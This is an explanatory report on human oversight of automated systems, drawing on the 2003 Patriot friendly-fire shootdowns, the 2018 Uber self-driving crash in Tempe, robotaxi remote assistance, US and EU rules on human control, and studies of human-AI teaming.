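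*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed existing procedures. The British inquiry treated the transponder as one of several contributory factors, which also included the software's criteria, the firing rules and the crew's training. The British account is more useful to designers, because some transponders will always fail and the rest of the system has to handle those failures.

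A second person is a useful check only if they can see something the first person can't. Involving more people did not prevent the next loss. On 2 April, a Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala for an Iraqi missile and notified an air-defence headquarters. According to a press report reposted by the AI Incident Database, the headquarters also designated the jet's path as a missile track. Patriots then shot down the jet.

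The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic", which would suit a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. If the software had identified all nine missiles and misclassified only one flight in 4,000 as a missile, it would have produced about ten false missile warnings, more than half of the total.

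The Board recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by changes to the software, displays and training, but it did not conclude that the automation had been a mistake. It counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

### Six seconds in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a woman pushing her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras. The table follows the NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*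 (2019).

| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and predicts no collision | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
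| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds off braking for one second | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding off braking | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control | Begins to steer left |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. The alert had come far too late to help the operator. Earlier in the trip, she had taken three seconds to respond when the car warned her that it was handing over control.

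She could have done much more by watching the road. Police determined that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g there, so from 44 mph it could have stopped in about 21 metres, a distance it covered in 1.1 seconds at that speed. If an operator needs 1.5 seconds to recognise the danger and brake, she would have had to see the pedestrian 2.6 seconds before impact to stop in time. Braking slightly later would still have made the collision less severe, or given the pedestrian time to get clear.

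The pedestrian had been on the road for at least 5.6 seconds before the crash. The car's video shows her only in the last two seconds, but investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found visibility considerably better than in the recording. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

The operator therefore had time, a view of the road, three weeks of training and working brakes, but she wasn't paying attention. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. According to phone records, it was streaming a television show. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the car as the probable cause.

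It also criticised the job Uber had given her. She had already completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and the NTSB described prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. Uber recorded its operators on camera but rarely checked the footage. Less than five months earlier, the company had also gone from two safety drivers per car to one (Fortune, 2019).

The software left the operator to deal with the hardest moments. Uber had programmed the one-second delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently, and because the operator could take over in the meantime. But the car gave her no signal when the delay began. If braking within the software's limits could no longer prevent a crash, the software would not brake hard just to lessen the impact.

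Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking in self-driving mode, because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other and the brakes weren't designed to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. Even if the driver didn't respond, it would have avoided the collision in 17 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

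After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in the car, monitored operators' attention in real time and left Volvo's emergency braking on. The braking is probably the most dependable of these changes, because it works even when neither operator is paying attention.

### When the car has the last word

Companies that run driverless taxis employ people who can help the cars from a distance. SAE International, which writes standards for the car industry, distinguishes two forms of help. In remote driving, a person steers or brakes the car in real time. In remote assistance, the car continues to drive itself, and a person gives it information or advice when it meets a situation it can't handle.

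Waymo says its remote staff belong to the second group. The car can reject their advice, so they don't have the authority that the Tempe operator had.

An adviser without the final say can still determine the outcome. Suppose a car stops behind a school bus and asks a remote worker whether the bus's warning lights are flashing. They are, but the worker sees only a blurred picture and answers "no". The car makes the final decision to pass, but bases it on the worker's mistake. To find out how often such answers determine the outcome, regulators would need to know how often cars ask for help, how often they reject the answer and how often the answer is wrong. The companies that Senator Markey questioned would not reveal even how often their cars ask for help.

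Time is less of a problem here than it was for the Patriot crew, as long as the car can wait safely. It becomes a problem if the car stops on a railway crossing or in front of a fire engine. A worker who notices a danger when the car hasn't requested help has even less control, because the worker can only send advice, which the software may reject, and can't make the car stop. In such cases the company controls the car mostly through earlier decisions, such as what the software may do and which streets the cars may use.

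### What the rules require

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each shot. A weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself can comply if, for example, a commander has used judgment in deciding where, when and against what to use it.

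The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and the US government has argued in United Nations talks that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. The directive's other requirements are more concrete, and include realistic testing, training, displays that trained operators can easily understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. One exception covers supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles against attacks that are very fast or involve many weapons at once, a job similar to Patriot's.

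Requiring human judgment would not by itself have saved the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down did exercise judgment in deciding to fire. The requirements for testing and training are more relevant, because a realistic test with thousands of friendly flights and some faulty transponders might have exposed the problem before the war.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must let overseers understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. It must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

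These rules cover information, skill, means and, to some extent, freedom to refuse, but neither article sets a minimum time for the overseer to respond. A system with a stop button and a two-second warning might seem to meet the specific requirements, although a regulator could object under Article 14's general requirement for effective oversight.

The Act would not have applied to Patriot, because it exempts systems used only for military purposes. It also leaves cars and many drones mainly to separate vehicle and aviation laws, so Article 14 doesn't directly govern a driverless taxi. Future technical rules under those laws have to take the Act's requirements into account.

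The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its original text applied Article 14 from 2 August 2026 to high-risk uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as machinery. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. Employers can check the current consolidated text to see which dates apply.

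### How much control is meaningful?

Campaigners against autonomous weapons popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" from 2013 because they feared that governments would count any person who pressed a button as in control. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it. The system must respond to the relevant facts and to the reasons that matter to the people responsible for it. The outcome must also be traceable to at least one person who understood both what the system could do and their own moral responsibility for it.

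The Patriot battery failed the first condition on 22 March. The most important fact was that the Tornado was friendly, and nothing in the battery's software or procedures responded to that fact. Having a person press the button didn't make the system any more responsive to it.

There are practical and moral arguments for meaningful control. People may have information that the software lacks, such as when friendly jets are due back. They can also be held responsible for a decision, which a machine can't. Many supporters add that a machine should never decide to kill a person, even if it would make fewer mistakes. Better software can weaken the first argument but not this last one.

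*Human-Swarm Partnerships*, by Steane, Oakes and colleagues, reviewed 55 papers on people who work with swarms of robots and found very little guidance for designers. They suggest meaningful human control as a foundation, and argue that people should keep "full decisional awareness" and a comprehensive understanding of the context. This is hard even with four robots, since operators in the RoboLeader experiments lost track of much of what was going on. With fifty drones, it is possible only if it means understanding what the group is doing rather than each drone.

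The military case for faster autonomy also starts from the limited time a person has to check each decision. *Human-guided autonomy* (Thomas, 2026) connects the question of how best to use autonomy with the use of drones in large numbers. Suppose ten missiles approach a base and the crew must fire at all of them within a minute. An operator who needs 20 seconds to check each one can check only three, so the base must fire at the other seven unchecked or let them through. An enemy can also jam the radio link, which makes a distant drone useless if it needs approval for every action.

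Human guidance is supposed to solve this by moving decisions to a time when people are less busy. A commander might allow automatic fire only at ballistic missiles, within a certain area and for the next hour, and require approval for anything that flies like an aircraft. This seems better than asking an operator to approve ten shots in a minute, because an operator working that fast can exercise little judgement.

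But guidance set in advance can be wrong too. People had chosen Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles long before the Tornado took off, and those criteria were far too broad for Iraq. Someone therefore needs to check whether the guidance still fits the situation and have the authority to change it. During the Iraq war, with few missiles and thousands of friendly flights, it would have made sense to slow the system down, but during a heavy missile attack it might make sense to speed it up.

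### Who takes the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and its makers, because the blame falls on the operator.

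The legal aftermath in Tempe fits her argument fairly well. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber in 2019, but the operator faced a charge of negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The NTSB, which doesn't assign legal blame, had traced the crash to both the operator's distraction and the company's poor safety culture.

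The operator arguably did have the power to prevent the crash. She was apparently streaming television while responsible for a two-tonne car, and an attentive person would probably have reacted in time. It would be strange to excuse her completely because her employer had also failed. But Elish's argument can apply even when the operator is at fault, because once investigators have found an inattentive person, others may stop asking who designed a job that makes inattention likely.

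Another reply is that operators don't always take the blame. US Central Command found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had followed their procedures. This finding may reflect how military investigations work rather than a general rule, since soldiers who follow orders have protection that a test driver lacks. Two cases are too few to show how often operators take the blame.

Holding operators responsible may keep them alert for a while, but the Tempe operator was at risk of prosecution, as any driver is, and still looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. An employer who wants attentive operators would do better to shorten shifts, check the cameras and add a second person.

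Legislators can also decide in advance who is responsible. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024, a person in the driver's seat of an authorised car is generally not criminally liable for how the car drives while it is driving itself. They can become liable again if the car signals them to take over and the time allowed for the handover runs out. Because the length of the warning affects liability, a fair rule would have to give people enough time to look up, understand the road and act.

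### How far do the experiments carry over?

Most research on human-agent teams uses less serious settings than these. Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, reviewed 104 experimental papers on human-AI teaming from 2015 to 2025. Gaming and entertainment made up 19% of them, aviation and defence 12%, emergency response 11%, and transport and driving 3%. Kargarnovin and colleagues see a shift towards high-stakes applications since 2020.

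That shift is smaller than it sounds. Kargarnovin and colleagues classified each paper by its task setting or intended use, so a "military" experiment may consist of students at a simulator. They didn't formally grade the quality of the studies because the methods varied so much. Only eight papers were mainly about autonomy and five about ethics, compared with 24 about performance, which leaves little evidence on who should make a decision.

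Some of that evidence supports human authority. In a simulated pandemic, teams deciding which patients to treat first reported more engagement and control when the AI advised and people decided, or when people chose which cases to pass to the AI, than when the AI decided everything. In a driving simulation, however, a program that switched control between a person and an AI only when a safety rule was about to be broken did better than either alone. These results are compatible because the first concerns whether people feel responsible for a moral decision, and the second concerns who can react best in time.

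In *When robots reshape teams*, Spenceley and Mehta (2026) tested a robot in a simulated search and rescue with 42 people. In three-minute trials, a mission commander and a safety officer searched a burning virtual building for victims, and a navigator gave them directions when they asked. The navigator was a researcher posing as a participant in some trials and a robot secretly controlled by a researcher in others.

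The robot did not reduce workload or improve performance. Teams found an average of 4.2 victims with the robot and 4.7 with the human navigator, which was not a significant difference. But Spenceley and Mehta had deliberately given both navigators the same information and abilities, so there was no reason to expect a gain. They also never tested a team without a navigator, so the study doesn't show whether adding a robot would help a fire brigade.

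People did treat the same advice differently when it came from the robot. Commanders trusted the robot less than the human navigator, and teams spent about six seconds stopped to discuss their next move, compared with one second with the human. In a real fire, the extra five seconds could be a useful check or a harmful delay, depending on whether the advice was good. In this experiment they were mostly wasted, because the robot was no worse than the human.

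Spenceley and Mehta also report that the two participants' brain activity was more synchronised when they worked with the robot, and suggest this is a hidden drawback of robot teammates. The evidence is weak. If they compared all 32 electrodes in four frequency bands and overall, they made 160 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about eight significant results. They report six and did not correct for the number of tests. The differences were also very small.

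Two laboratory findings deserve more confidence because each matches one of the two accident inquiries. Experiments show that people check a machine less once it has worked well for a while, and the Tempe operator did the same. Experiments also show that people follow wrong advice when nothing in front of them contradicts it, as the Patriot crew did. The inquiries can't prove that the accidents had the same causes as the errors in the experiments, but the causes probably overlapped.

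The rates at which participants caught errors are much less likely to carry over to real operations. In the convoy experiments on transparency, a third of RoboLeader's suggestions were wrong, so participants soon had reason to expect errors. By contrast, Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash. An experiment with frequent errors probably overestimates how many errors a real operator would catch after months of uneventful shifts.

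Employers could measure how often operators notice failures by staging harmless ones during ordinary work. Airports already do something similar when they insert fake weapons into the X-ray images that security staff check.
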